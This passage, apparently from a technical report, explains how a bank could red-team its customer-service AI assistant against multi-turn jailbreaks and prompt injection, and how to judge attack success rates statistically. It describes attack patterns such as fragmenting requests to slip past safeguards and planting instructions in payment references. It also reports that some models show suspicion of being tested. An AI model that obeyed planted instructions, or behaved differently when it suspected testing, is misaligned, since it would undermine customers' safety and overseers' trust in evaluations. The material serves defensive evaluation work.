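These differences don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the single prompts and the conversations came from separate sets of attacks. Amazon's models may have handled some of the disguises in the single prompts badly. Even so, the results are good evidence that a bank can't estimate one rate from the other.

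The two Grok rows describe the same model with reasoning mode on and off. In this mode, the model works through a problem before it replies. Switching it on lowered the multi-turn success rate by 44.83 points. A developer at the bank who switched it off to get faster replies could double the success rate of these attacks without changing the model.

Conley and Chang make three recommendations:

1. Publish success rates for each attack strategy with every model release.
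2. Consider holding back a deployment if success rates rise by more than three points for any of the three most effective attack techniques or the three weakest content types.
3. Review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

The first would help the bank most. The second relies on techniques and content types from the single-prompt tests, so it could miss a model that had worsened only in conversations. The third would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study, and pass a model that failed 60% of both kinds of test. The bank should set a limit on the multi-turn rate itself.

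The study's design is a bigger limit on its usefulness to the bank than Cisco's interest in selling AI security products. Conley and Chang tested base models, without the instructions, filters and tools that a deployer adds. They deliberately included difficult attacks, so the success rates don't estimate how often real attackers succeed. They also acknowledge that their attacks may underrepresent long conversations and tool use. In most harm categories, each model faced only about five attacks, so a single success moved its rate by about 20 percentage points.

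### Choosing values for each axis

In Conley and Chang's results, attack success varied much more between models than between strategies. The most and least vulnerable models were 80.41 points apart overall, while the average across all models ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Conley and Chang argue that results for each strategy matter because models differ so much within a strategy, by 79.51 to 89.25 points. But those gaps are close to the overall gap, so they mostly reflect that some models are weaker than others.

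A better reason to separate strategies is that a single session score can work well on fragmentation but badly on aggregation, as Mishra and colleagues' fixed-weight formula did. The bank should therefore test all five patterns of risk accumulation, regardless of how often each succeeds on average against other companies' models.

Attack success rates varied more by harm category in Cisco's study, from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Neither category is the bank's main concern. Public test collections focus on content that is dangerous no matter who receives it, whereas a customer's address is harmless when the assistant gives it to that customer. A model's general safety training may offer little protection against giving it to someone else. The bank therefore needs to write its own test goals, using fictional customers, and define what counts as a disclosure or an unauthorised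 action.

To decide how long the tests should be, the bank can start from the specification of its session score. The score uses a cumulative sum, and an attacker who alternates suspicious and harmless turns sets off its alarm on turn 15, so a test that stops at turn 10 can't show whether the alarm works. Published tests often stop earlier. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), a study of automated attacks on a small open model, allowed seven turns. The bank should test well beyond turn 15 and also spread some attacks over several sessions.

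The entry point matters because customers aren't the only people whose words reach the model. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a document or a tool's output. The bank's assistant looks up recent payments, so anyone who sends a customer money could plant instructions in the payment reference. A filter that checks only customers' messages would never examine that text. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, its memory is another entry point, because text planted there could influence a later session.

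OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an external test of indirect injections by the security company Gray Swan, based on 1,810 selected attacks. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered coding, computer use and other tools, so it doesn't provide a rate for payment references, but its results justify giving payment references their own row in the matrix.

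Language can affect both the model and the guardrail. A scorer that looks for English phrases will miss an attack in Polish, and a customer can change language halfway through a conversation. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a test plan for commercial guardrails, includes attacks in several languages and checks whether products block harmless messages that mix languages or scripts. The bank needs both kinds of test, because a guardrail that stops attacks in Polish might also block harmless messages from Polish-speaking customers.

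The last axis, configuration, covers the model version, the reasoning mode, the bank's standing instructions, the tools and the guardrail settings. Dou and Yang found that giving their target model simulated tools raised the success rate of one attack method from 51.0% to 56.0% but lowered the rates of two others, from 91.0% to 78.0% and from 76.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that those two methods depend on. Testing the bank's assistant without its tools could overstate some risks, understate others, and miss unauthorised address changes altogether.

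A single conversation can involve two models. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Deployers that do something similar should test conversations that switch to the replacement model.

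### Scripted and adaptive attackers

A *scripted* test sends the same messages whatever the assistant replies. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. A person or a program can run either kind.

Scripts stop making sense when the assistant does something unexpected. For example, the fourth message of a script might assume that the assistant has just confirmed a customer's town. If the assistant refused, that message makes no sense, and the rest of the conversation is no longer a serious attack. The test still counts as a success for the bank, although a real attacker would have tried something else.

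Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five automated attack methods on 159 harmful requests, with the same limits on attempts and the same judges. Two of the methods write each message in response to the conversation so far, and three plan the messages in advance. The two adaptive methods did better on all four models tested:

| Target model | Adaptive methods | Methods with planned messages |
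|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% and 67.3% | 17.6% to 44.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% and 25.2% | 7.6% to 11.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.1% and 63.5% | 17.6% to 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.0% and 45.9% | 18.9% to 34.6% |

The methods differ in other ways too, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the method that did best on three of the four models and replaced only the part that writes the messages with the corresponding part of each other method. Success fell substantially every time. The planned methods could also reword a message after a refusal, which a fixed script can't do, so the comparison may understate the weakness of scripts.

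Fixed tests can also exaggerate a new model's progress if the prompts were written to defeat older models. OpenAI had attacking models write prompts to get past earlier GPT models, then tested GPT-6 Astra on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores were expected. Any new model that didn't share their exact weaknesses would look better on these prompts, even if it had just as many weaknesses of its own. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The bank should likewise keep some attack methods from the people who build its session score.

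Adaptive tests should carry more weight in the bank's file, because a failed attack is better evidence of resistance if the attacker was free to adapt. A successful attack reveals a weakness whether or not it was scripted. Scripted tests send every version the same messages, so they are still useful for checking that a new version stops an attack that an earlier version stopped.

The attacker in a test should have the same powers as a real customer. Some automated attackers can delete a refused exchange from the conversation and continue. On 47 of 200 harmful requests, Dou and Yang's system succeeded where the original version of the same attack failed, and in 36 of those 47 it had deleted at least one refused exchange. If the bank's app lets customers edit earlier messages, its testers need the same ability, and the session score should keep counting the deleted turns. If the app doesn't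 allow editing, an attacker that can delete exchanges is stronger than any customer.

### Automated and human testers

Automated attackers can run hundreds of conversations overnight and repeat them on the assistant's next version. People are slower, but they may notice that the assistant treats joint accounts oddly, or think of a way to split a task that no one programmed into the attack software. SecureIQLab uses automated scripts for scale and consistency, and human testers for creativity.

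Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows what human testers can add. Over about 74 hours, testers from Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software attacks, and they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model the target or overall purpose. The safeguards blocked them when they stated the purpose.

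Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, so the damage may have been small. The method matters more to the bank. It was fragmentation, in one case across fresh conversations. A customer could combine the assistant's answers with another chatbot's in the same way, and the bank's logs would contain only part of the attack.

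Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs' human attackers had different tasks, so the results don't prove that people are better attackers. The results are a reason to use both automated and human attackers, with people concentrating on the harms that would be worst for customers.

The tests should also resemble real customer conversations. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A fictional customer named "Test User 7" with no payment history could reveal the test and make the bank's assistant look safer than it is.

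### Guardrails on and off

Suppose 10% of attacks on the bank's complete system succeed. The guardrails may have stopped most of the attacks, or the model may have refused them without any help. The bank can find out by repeating the tests with each guardrail switched off. These invented results are for 200 attacks on each configuration:

| Message filter | Session score | Successful attacks | Rate |
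|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60 | 30% |
| On | Off | 50 | 25% |
| Off | On | 24 | 12% |
| On | On | 20 | 10% |

Adding the session score to the message filter cuts the attack success rate by 15 points, from 25% to 10%. The message filter cuts it by only two points when the session score is already on. If the rate with both guardrails off had been 11%, the complete system's rate would still be 10%, but the bank could claim almost no benefit from its guardrails.

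Each configuration needs its own adaptive conversations, because a real attacker might react to an extra identity check by slowing down or starting a new session. The bank could run the saved text of the 50 successful attacks from the second row through the session score to see where alarms would have sounded, but this would leave out such reactions and probably make the score look too effective. The bank should run these tests on a copy of the system with fictional customers, because switching off guardrails on the live service would expose real customers. It can't switch off safeguards that the provider runs, so "off" refers only to the bank's own controls.

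How much a guardrail helps also depends on the model behind it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks that contained traps, such as ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a policy that told the model when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the share of tasks with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests didn't involve multi-turn attacks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a guardrail's measured benefit will carry over to a new model.

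Standing instructions can make a large difference too. Without any, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 5.33% of harmful single-turn prompts. With the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer service, the rate fell to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that the instructions also helped in multi-turn tests, as it had found for Claude Opus 5 in July. A bank that uses the model through the API writes its own instructions, so it can't rely on the lower figure.

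The bank needs to test attacks and harmless conversations under both settings, because counting blocks doesn't measure a guardrail's contribution. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean the drop came from fewer false alarms. But a guardrail that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

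A purchased guardrail needs the same testing. SecureIQLab's plan has 32 scenarios, including eight that check for false alarms, and its testers use slow, multi-turn attempts to extract information. But they set up each product with the vendor's recommended defaults, and no scenario is dedicated to multi-turn attacks. The closest one covers repeated questions that try to reconstruct the assistant's hidden instructions. A product that logged every attack and stopped none would receive 25% of the available marks for security. The bank would need separate results for multi-turn attacks, measured at its own thresholds.

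### What the laboratories disclose

AI companies publish *system cards*, which report on the testing of new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests in which automated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes a case only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. The attackers differed from those used in training, and OpenAI charts the results against the number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI tested the model alone, without its production safeguards.

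OpenAI also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user reacts to the model. It scores the model by the share of its replies that comply with policy. A 20-reply conversation with one dangerous reply would score 95%, so the score could be high even if every conversation contained a failure. The bank should report the share of conversations with at least one failure, because a single reply can disclose an address.

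The card does include something close to a guardrail comparison. OpenAI tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In most of these conversations, no single message reveals the user's intent, which is the problem the bank's session score is meant to solve. The bank can use the same method, but it can't rely on the results, which cover only OpenAI's safeguard and those two subjects.

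Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports multi-turn tests in which a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model towards harm. The model did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic ran the tests with and without the claude.ai instructions, but always without production safeguards such as real-time monitoring.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic also tested the model with its safeguards on. An automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times, was told when the safeguards blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check determined whether the attacker had achieved a concrete goal, such as copying data out of a test system. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This test is a good template for the bank's own, where the attacker's goal could be to change a fictional customer's address and the check could look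 up the address afterwards.

Both companies disclose far more than a single success rate. Their results can help the bank choose a supplier, but they can't replace tests of its own system. Each card also covers only particular model versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for both 5.1 models about ten weeks after their card came out, so the bank should ask for results for the version it rents.

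### A matrix for the bank

The bank serves customers in English and Polish. Its matrix covers the version of the assistant that customers use, with all its tools and its usual reasoning mode. The testers made 20 attempts per tested cell with the bank's guardrails on and 20 with them off, for a total of 520 attempts across all tested cells.

| Attack and forbidden result | English, 8 turns | English, 40 turns | English, several sessions | Polish, 8 turns |
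|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: another customer's address | Adaptive, people and software | Adaptive, software | Adaptive, people | Scripted |
| Fragmentation: a guide to evading fraud checks | Adaptive, software | Adaptive, software | **Untested** | Scripted |
| Gradual conditioning: an address change without a full identity check | Adaptive, people and software | Adaptive, software | Not applicable | **Untested** |
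| Drift of purpose: invented evidence for a payment dispute | Adaptive, software | **Untested** | Not applicable | **Untested** |
| Poisoned context typed by the customer: a new card sent to a stranger | Adaptive, people and software | **Untested** | Not applicable | Scripted |
| Poisoned context in a payment reference: a new card sent to a stranger | Adaptive, people | **Untested** | **Untested** | **Untested** |

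The three cells are marked "not applicable" because the assistant has no memory of earlier sessions. An attacker who has worn down its refusals or planted a false policy has to begin again in a new session. Aggregation and fragmentation still work across sessions, because the attacker keeps the answers. If the bank added a memory feature, it would have to test all three cells. The matrix has no row for text planted in the bank's help pages, on the grounds that only staff can edit those pages. An auditor should check that this is true.

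The bank did not test fragmentation over several sessions because it already knew that the session score resets to zero each time. It tested aggregation under the same conditions and plans to test both once its score follows customers between sessions. Until then, it should record this cell as a known weakness of the score. The model might still refuse some of these requests, but the bank has no evidence of how many.

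For Polish, the bank had translated scripts but no Polish-speaking testers, so it could not run adaptive attacks or reliably judge unexpected replies. It has weak evidence for the three cells it tested with scripts and no evidence for the three it did not test. The bank could remove the address and card tools from Polish conversations until it finds suitable testers.

The testers ran out of time for the other cells. They gave drift over 40 turns a low priority because staff review the evidence in every payment dispute. Poisoned context over 40 turns deserves a higher priority, since a false policy planted at the start could still influence the assistant long after the session score had fallen back to zero. The most urgent gap is the payment reference over several sessions. The text stays in the customer's payment history, so the assistant could read it again whenever it looks up those payments,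 even in a new session.

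## What an attack success rate does and does not show

The bank's testers made 260 attempts on the assistant with its guardrails on. If none succeeded, the bank could report an attack success rate of 0%. Another team could test the same assistant in the same week and correctly report 20%, because the rate depends on how many tries each attacker gets, who judges the replies, and whether a success in the middle of a conversation counts. Even if both teams made the same choices, 260 failed attempts wouldn't prove that the true rate was zero.

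### The attempt budget

Zhang and colleagues ran their five automated attack methods under two budgets. Under the generous one, each method worked as its inventors had designed it and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target model. Under the tight one, every method had at most ten exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no fresh start after a failure. On GPT-5, the success rates were:

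| Attack method | Generous budget | Tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Chain of Attack probably lost the most because it relies on backing up and trying again when a conversation stalls. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker can also switch to a new approach after a failure. Crescendo did about as well with the tight budget, and its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget can hardly help an attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance. This suggests that two runs over the same 159 requests can easily differ by five points.

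The bank's stated requirement assumes an attacker with a genuine account and a few hours. Such an attacker could send far more than ten messages, so a test limited to ten would not support the bank's claim. A limit that small would be realistic only if the assistant enforced it, for example by locking customers out after three refusals.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts whole conversations instead of messages. The researchers trained a small model to attack other models, adapt to their replies and decide when to stop. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 38.4% of the same 159 requests with one conversation per request (attack success rate at 1, or ASR@1) and on 74.2% with ten (ASR@10). Against GPT-5.4, the figures were 53.5% and 91.8%.

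The bank can't calculate the success rate over ten attempts from the rate for one, so it has to run the repeated attempts. If every conversation with Astra had an independent 38.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − 0.384)¹⁰, or 99.2%. The measured figure is much lower because some requests succeed on almost any try while others fail nearly every time. A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk from a persistent attacker, since 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

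The bank should count every message the assistant received, including attempts that the attack software discarded. Chain of Attack averaged only 2.7 turns in one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, but that figure leaves out the turns the software deleted.

### The judge

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues first counted successes using the judge that came with each attack method, then counted only those that three judges all accepted. All the judges were language models. Two of the three answered yes or no, and the third rated harmfulness on a five-point scale. On GPT-4o, Foot-In-The-Door and X-Teaming had similar success rates by their own judges, 86.8% and 87.9%, but the stricter count reduced these to 17.6% and 72.6%.

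Some drop was almost inevitable, because the panel included each method's own type of judge. The 17.6% isn't the true rate either, because a method that stops as soon as a lenient judge accepts a reply may abandon a conversation that would soon have produced something worse. Feng and colleagues found signs of this in two other methods, which stop when a particular classifier labels a reply a success. A second, stricter classifier accepted only 61.6% of one method's successes and 51.6% of the other's.

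The budget and the judge together can greatly change an attack's success rate. Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1% of requests to GPT-5 with the generous budget and its own judge, but on only 11.3% with the tight budget and three judges.

Judges may also measure different things. Feng and colleagues tested a single-prompt attack that disguises the text of a request. When they used it against a small Llama model, Qwen3Guard classified 75.6% of the attempts as successes, while two other classifiers counted about 1%. Qwen3Guard rates how unsafe a reply is, whereas the other two assess whether the reply does what the attacker asked. A garbled reply that repeats parts of a harmful request could look unsafe without helping anyone, which may explain the gap.

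A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Feng and colleagues had the judges from Crescendo and X-Teaming rescore replies that each had already accepted as successful attacks. Crescendo's judge accepted only 82.8% of its replies again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. In 71% of the cases where Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, the score fell from at least 80 out of 100 to zero, so most of these reversals weren't small shifts across a threshold. The researchers rechecked only accepted replies, so the test doesn't show how many successes the judges had missed.

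*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a panel of three judges and recorded where they disagreed. An automated attacker pursued five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal and model. The same three models were the judges, and they scored every reply from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for complete, directly usable help. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. This happened in four of the 15 conversations, and all three judges agreed in each.

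Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the success rate. But in several other rounds, a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel. This supports using more than one judge, especially for partial answers, though 15 conversations are too few to estimate how often a single judge is wrong or to show whether models judge their own replies leniently. Until someone tests for such leniency, the bank shouldn't use its rented model as the only judge of its own assistant.

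It matters more for the bank that Owiredu-Ashley's judges saw the attacker's goal and the latest reply, but not the earlier replies. A message filter doesn't see the earlier replies either, so a test with such judges could miss the same attacks that the filter misses. The bank's judges therefore need to see the whole conversation.

An automatic check can replace the judge for goals such as changing an address or getting the full address disclosed. People need to decide whether several answers add up to a guide to evading fraud checks. Their time is best spent reviewing every conversation that the automated judge marks as a success, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge correctly marks 90% of successes but also marks 5% of failures as successes. The reported success rate would be 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes would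 be false.

The attacking software also needs checking, because it may refuse to write attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of Owiredu-Ashley's requests to write them. A model trained to write attacks still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. The paper describes these refusals as three of ten possible turns, but its averages imply about 41 rounds with Gemini, so the effect was probably small.

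In earlier 30-turn runs, the attacker often stopped pursuing its goal after about turn 15 and began thanking the target for its insights. The same could happen in the bank's 40-turn tests, so someone should read the later turns before the bank counts those conversations as failed attacks.

### Which turn counts

A tester can count an attack as successful if any reply gives the attacker what they wanted, or only if the last reply does, and this choice can change the success rate a lot. Feng and colleagues tested GOAT, an automated attacker that always continues for ten turns, on a small Llama model. GOAT succeeded on 5.0% of requests when only the last reply counted and on 66.7% when any reply counted.

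The success rate also depends on how many turns an any-turn rule covers. Another method succeeded on 61.6% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini by the last reply, but on only 28.9% within the first ten turns. Its conversations lasted 10.9 turns on average, and many of its successes came too late to count under a ten-turn limit.

Feng and colleagues score only the last reply for their main results. They argue that counting a success at any turn gives a multi-turn attacker several chances while a single-turn attacker gets one, and that without a limit an attacker could keep asking until something worked by luck. Scoring the last reply gives every method one chance. It also favours attackers that recognise success and stop. When an attacker with a fixed seven-turn plan had succeeded at some point in a conversation, it carried on, and up to 30.8% of those conversations ended with a reply that didn't count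 as a success.

This argument is good when the goal is to compare attack methods, but the bank wants to know how often its customers come to harm. If the assistant reveals an address at turn 5 and refuses to repeat it at turn 8, the attacker still has the address. Feng and colleagues accept that a later refusal can't undo an earlier reply, and they publish any-turn results separately. For a deployer, the rate of success at any turn should be the main figure.

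Even that rule is too narrow for fragmentation and aggregation, where no single reply contains the forbidden result. The bank could count an attempt as successful if the attacker has obtained the result by the end, whether from one reply or several together. If an attack is spread over several sessions, the judge would need to see every session. The bank should also record the turn at which the result was complete.

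Judging every turn gives an unreliable judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks, independently each time, it will report a false success in about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations. This is another reason for people to confirm the successes it reports.

### Conversations or repeated attempts

Multi-turn attacks might succeed mainly because they give the attacker more tries. Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that automated multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn attacks. If so, the attack success rate from ten-turn conversations mostly reflects the number of tries rather than the conversation itself.

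Many published comparisons can't show whether multi-turn attacks succeed more often because the attacker adapts or because it gets more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, against 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition, because some requests are much harder than others, as the results for GPT-6 Astra showed. Still, the comparison allowed the single-turn attacker only one attempt, and five might have closed much of the gap.

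*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks based on the same harmful intents and finds that the multi-turn attacks succeed more often. The shared intents make this better evidence, because easier goals can't explain the difference. But a different system wrote the single-turn prompts. Each conversation also contains several messages, and the comparison doesn't show how often the same number of separate prompts would have succeeded.

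Owiredu-Ashley's results support the sceptics. Three of the four successes came in the first round. In the fourth, the model first refused, then helped in round two after the attacker recast the request as security training. The new wording might have worked as well in a fresh conversation. In the conversations that failed, the models' refusals became firmer. But the attacker had trained only on single-turn examples, so it may have been bad at long conversations.

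Multi-turn attacks also succeed partly because they are repeated. Zhang and colleagues ran one fixed strategy repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, and compared the results with runs that each followed a different prepared strategy. After enough runs, the two approaches did about equally well.

Whether a multi-turn attack achieves more than repeated single requests may depend on the harm. A single reply can contain a complete phishing email, so an attacker can keep asking for one in new conversations until the model writes it. But if the bank's assistant always refuses to give out an address and still confirms towns and branches, repeating the direct request won't help, while an aggregation attack made up of small questions will. A false policy typed by the customer also works only within the conversation where it was typed.

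If Yang and colleagues are right about a particular harm, the bank needs only to test it with many single messages and report the success rate for a stated number of tries. The most useful defence would then be a limit on tries that carries over between sessions. If they are wrong, single-message tests will understate the risk, and the bank needs to test with long adaptive conversations and use a guardrail that checks the conversation history.

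The bank can check whether the conversation itself helps the attacker by giving the same attacker eight messages in each of two tests. In the first, all eight messages belong to one conversation. In the second, each message opens a new session, but the attacker can still use the earlier replies. The attacker has the same information in both tests, and only the assistant's memory differs. If the success rates are similar, the conversation adds little for that harm. The bank should run the comparison separately for each forbidden result, and start with the guardrails off, because a guardrail that scores whole sessions would treat the two tests differently.

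### What zero successes prove

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this outcome just 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For larger tests, the bound is very close to 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of attempts.

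| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In most harm categories, Conley and Chang tested each model with only about five attacks. A model that resisted all of them could still fail almost half the time. Conley and Chang's margins of error use a common approximation that wrongly gives a margin of zero when no attack succeeds. They warn that it may understate the uncertainty when there are few attacks. The bank should use the exact formula instead.

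The bank's 260 failed attempts put an upper bound of 1.1% on the average attack success rate across the 13 cells it tested. With only 20 attempts per cell, the bound for any one cell is 14%. If attacks in one cell succeeded 13% of the time and attacks in the other 12 never did, the average would be 1%, and the testers would have a 6% chance of seeing no successes. Lowering the bound to 1% for every cell would take about 3,900 conversations. The bank could reasonably focus its testing on the worst harms, such as sending a card to a stranger, and accept higher bounds for the rest.

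Each of the 13 bounds also has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the bank would have to raise each one from 14% to about 24%.

The formula assumes a perfect judge. If staff found that the judge recognised only 70% of successes, the 1% bound from 300 attempts would rise to about 1.4%. With a perfect judge, one confirmed success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so a single success is no reason to discard a test. A bank that reports one success in 300 attempts has given better evidence than a bank that reports none in 20.

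### Several attacks in one conversation

These bounds are valid only if the attempts are independent, and attempts in the same conversation rarely are. If the assistant has accepted a false policy at turn 2, several later attacks may succeed because of it. If the assistant has lost its tools because of the session score, every later attempt to change an address will fail. In either case, the tester records several results that come from one event.

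Conley and Chang counted 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. Their margins of error treat each attack as a separate trial. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same conversation. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would carry the same information. The study doesn't report ρ, so the table uses assumed values. It applies them to the 24.68% success rate against GPT-5.4, which faced about 466 attacks if the models had equal shares.

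| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks, all models | Margin of error for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6,986 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3,969 | ±5.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2,409 | ±6.7 points |
| 1 | 4.8 | 1,456 | ±8.6 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, the plausible range for GPT-5.4 widens from about 21–29% to 18–31%. With ranges this much wider, the largest differences between models in the study would still be clear, but many of the smaller ones would not.

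The correction matters more when a test finds no successes. If the bank made 300 attacks at 4.8 per conversation, they would come from only about 62 conversations. The upper bound would be about 2.9% instead of 1% with a correlation of 0.5, and 4.7% with a correlation of 1. The bank can't estimate the correlation from such a test, because every outcome is the same. The cautious solution is to count each conversation once, however many attacks it contains.

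Separate conversations can also be variations on the same attack. Three hundred conversations based on ten scripts, with small changes in wording, are closer to ten attempts than to 300. An auditor should ask how many different attacks the testers tried as well as how many conversations they held.

### When the testers stop

A bank that keeps testing until it gets a good result will eventually get one. Suppose attacks succeed 15% of the time, and the bank tests in batches of 20 attacks. Each batch has a 3.9% chance of containing no successes, but if the bank runs ten batches, it has a 33% chance of getting at least one such batch. If it reports only that batch, it will claim an upper bound of 14% on the success rate, which is below the true rate.

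The simplest protection is to fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them. If the bank repairs a weakness halfway through, it should keep the earlier results on file and start a new count for the repaired version, because the old version's failures and the attacks it resisted provide little evidence about the new one.

Fixed plans waste effort, however, because testers can't follow up on weaknesses or stop when the answer is clear. With an ordinary significance test, a tester who checks after every case and stops at the first significant result will eventually report a problem even in a sound system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets testers choose each case in light of earlier results and stop at any time.

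Their method treats the audit as a series of bets against the system. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each test that the system will do worse than its target. If the system meets its target, the capital can't grow on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever the auditor stops. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α. Statisticians call a running total with this property an *e-process*.

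Suppose the bank claims that the assistant resists at least 95% of attacks of every common type, and the auditor bets that for some type the figure is 85%. The auditor multiplies the capital by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89, each time the assistant resists, and by 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 3, each time an attack succeeds. If the true resistance rate is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. Three successful attacks in the first five tests raise the capital to 21.6, and the auditor can stop and reject the claim. Three in the first six raise it to only 19.3, so the auditor has to continue testing.

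Passing the audit requires a separate calculation. Zhou and colleagues test two opposing hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that every group of cases above a certain size meets the target. Rejecting it means that the system has a weakness.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will settle on failing cases within a budget of m tests. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

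They prove that no valid method can usefully test the auditor's null before test m, because the search might still find something. From then on the auditor bets that the system does better than the target. If the bank's auditor set m at 100 and bet on 99% resistance, the assistant would have to resist 73 attacks in a row, starting with the hundredth, to pass at the 5% level. A larger m makes the audit stricter.

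In simulations with a language model answering science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could find it in 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed weaknesses, so the faulty system passed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this result is mathematically correct and easy to misread. A pass shows that the system is robust in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any existing weakness, and only as the budget grows without limit, conditions that no security firm can promise to meet.

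The researchers haven't tested the method on multi-turn attacks. To use it, the bank would have to define the population of attacks, because the guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of that population (5% in the experiments). Each test should also be a fresh conversation, so that an earlier attack doesn't change the odds of the next. Under those conditions, the method suits a bank that wants skilled testers to follow their instincts, and it is particularly good at proving a weakness quickly.

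### Attacks nobody tried

An upper bound applies to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled, in the proportions in which they sampled them. Suppose the bank has a bound of 1% for the types it tested, but a share w of real attacks belongs to types it didn't test. Those could succeed every time, so the overall rate could be as high as

(1 − w) × 1% + w.

If w is 10%, that comes to 10.9%. Another 10,000 attempts with the tested types would barely change that figure. The bank can't estimate w from its tests, because they don't show what other attackers will do. The eight untested cells in its matrix are the part of w that the bank knows about.

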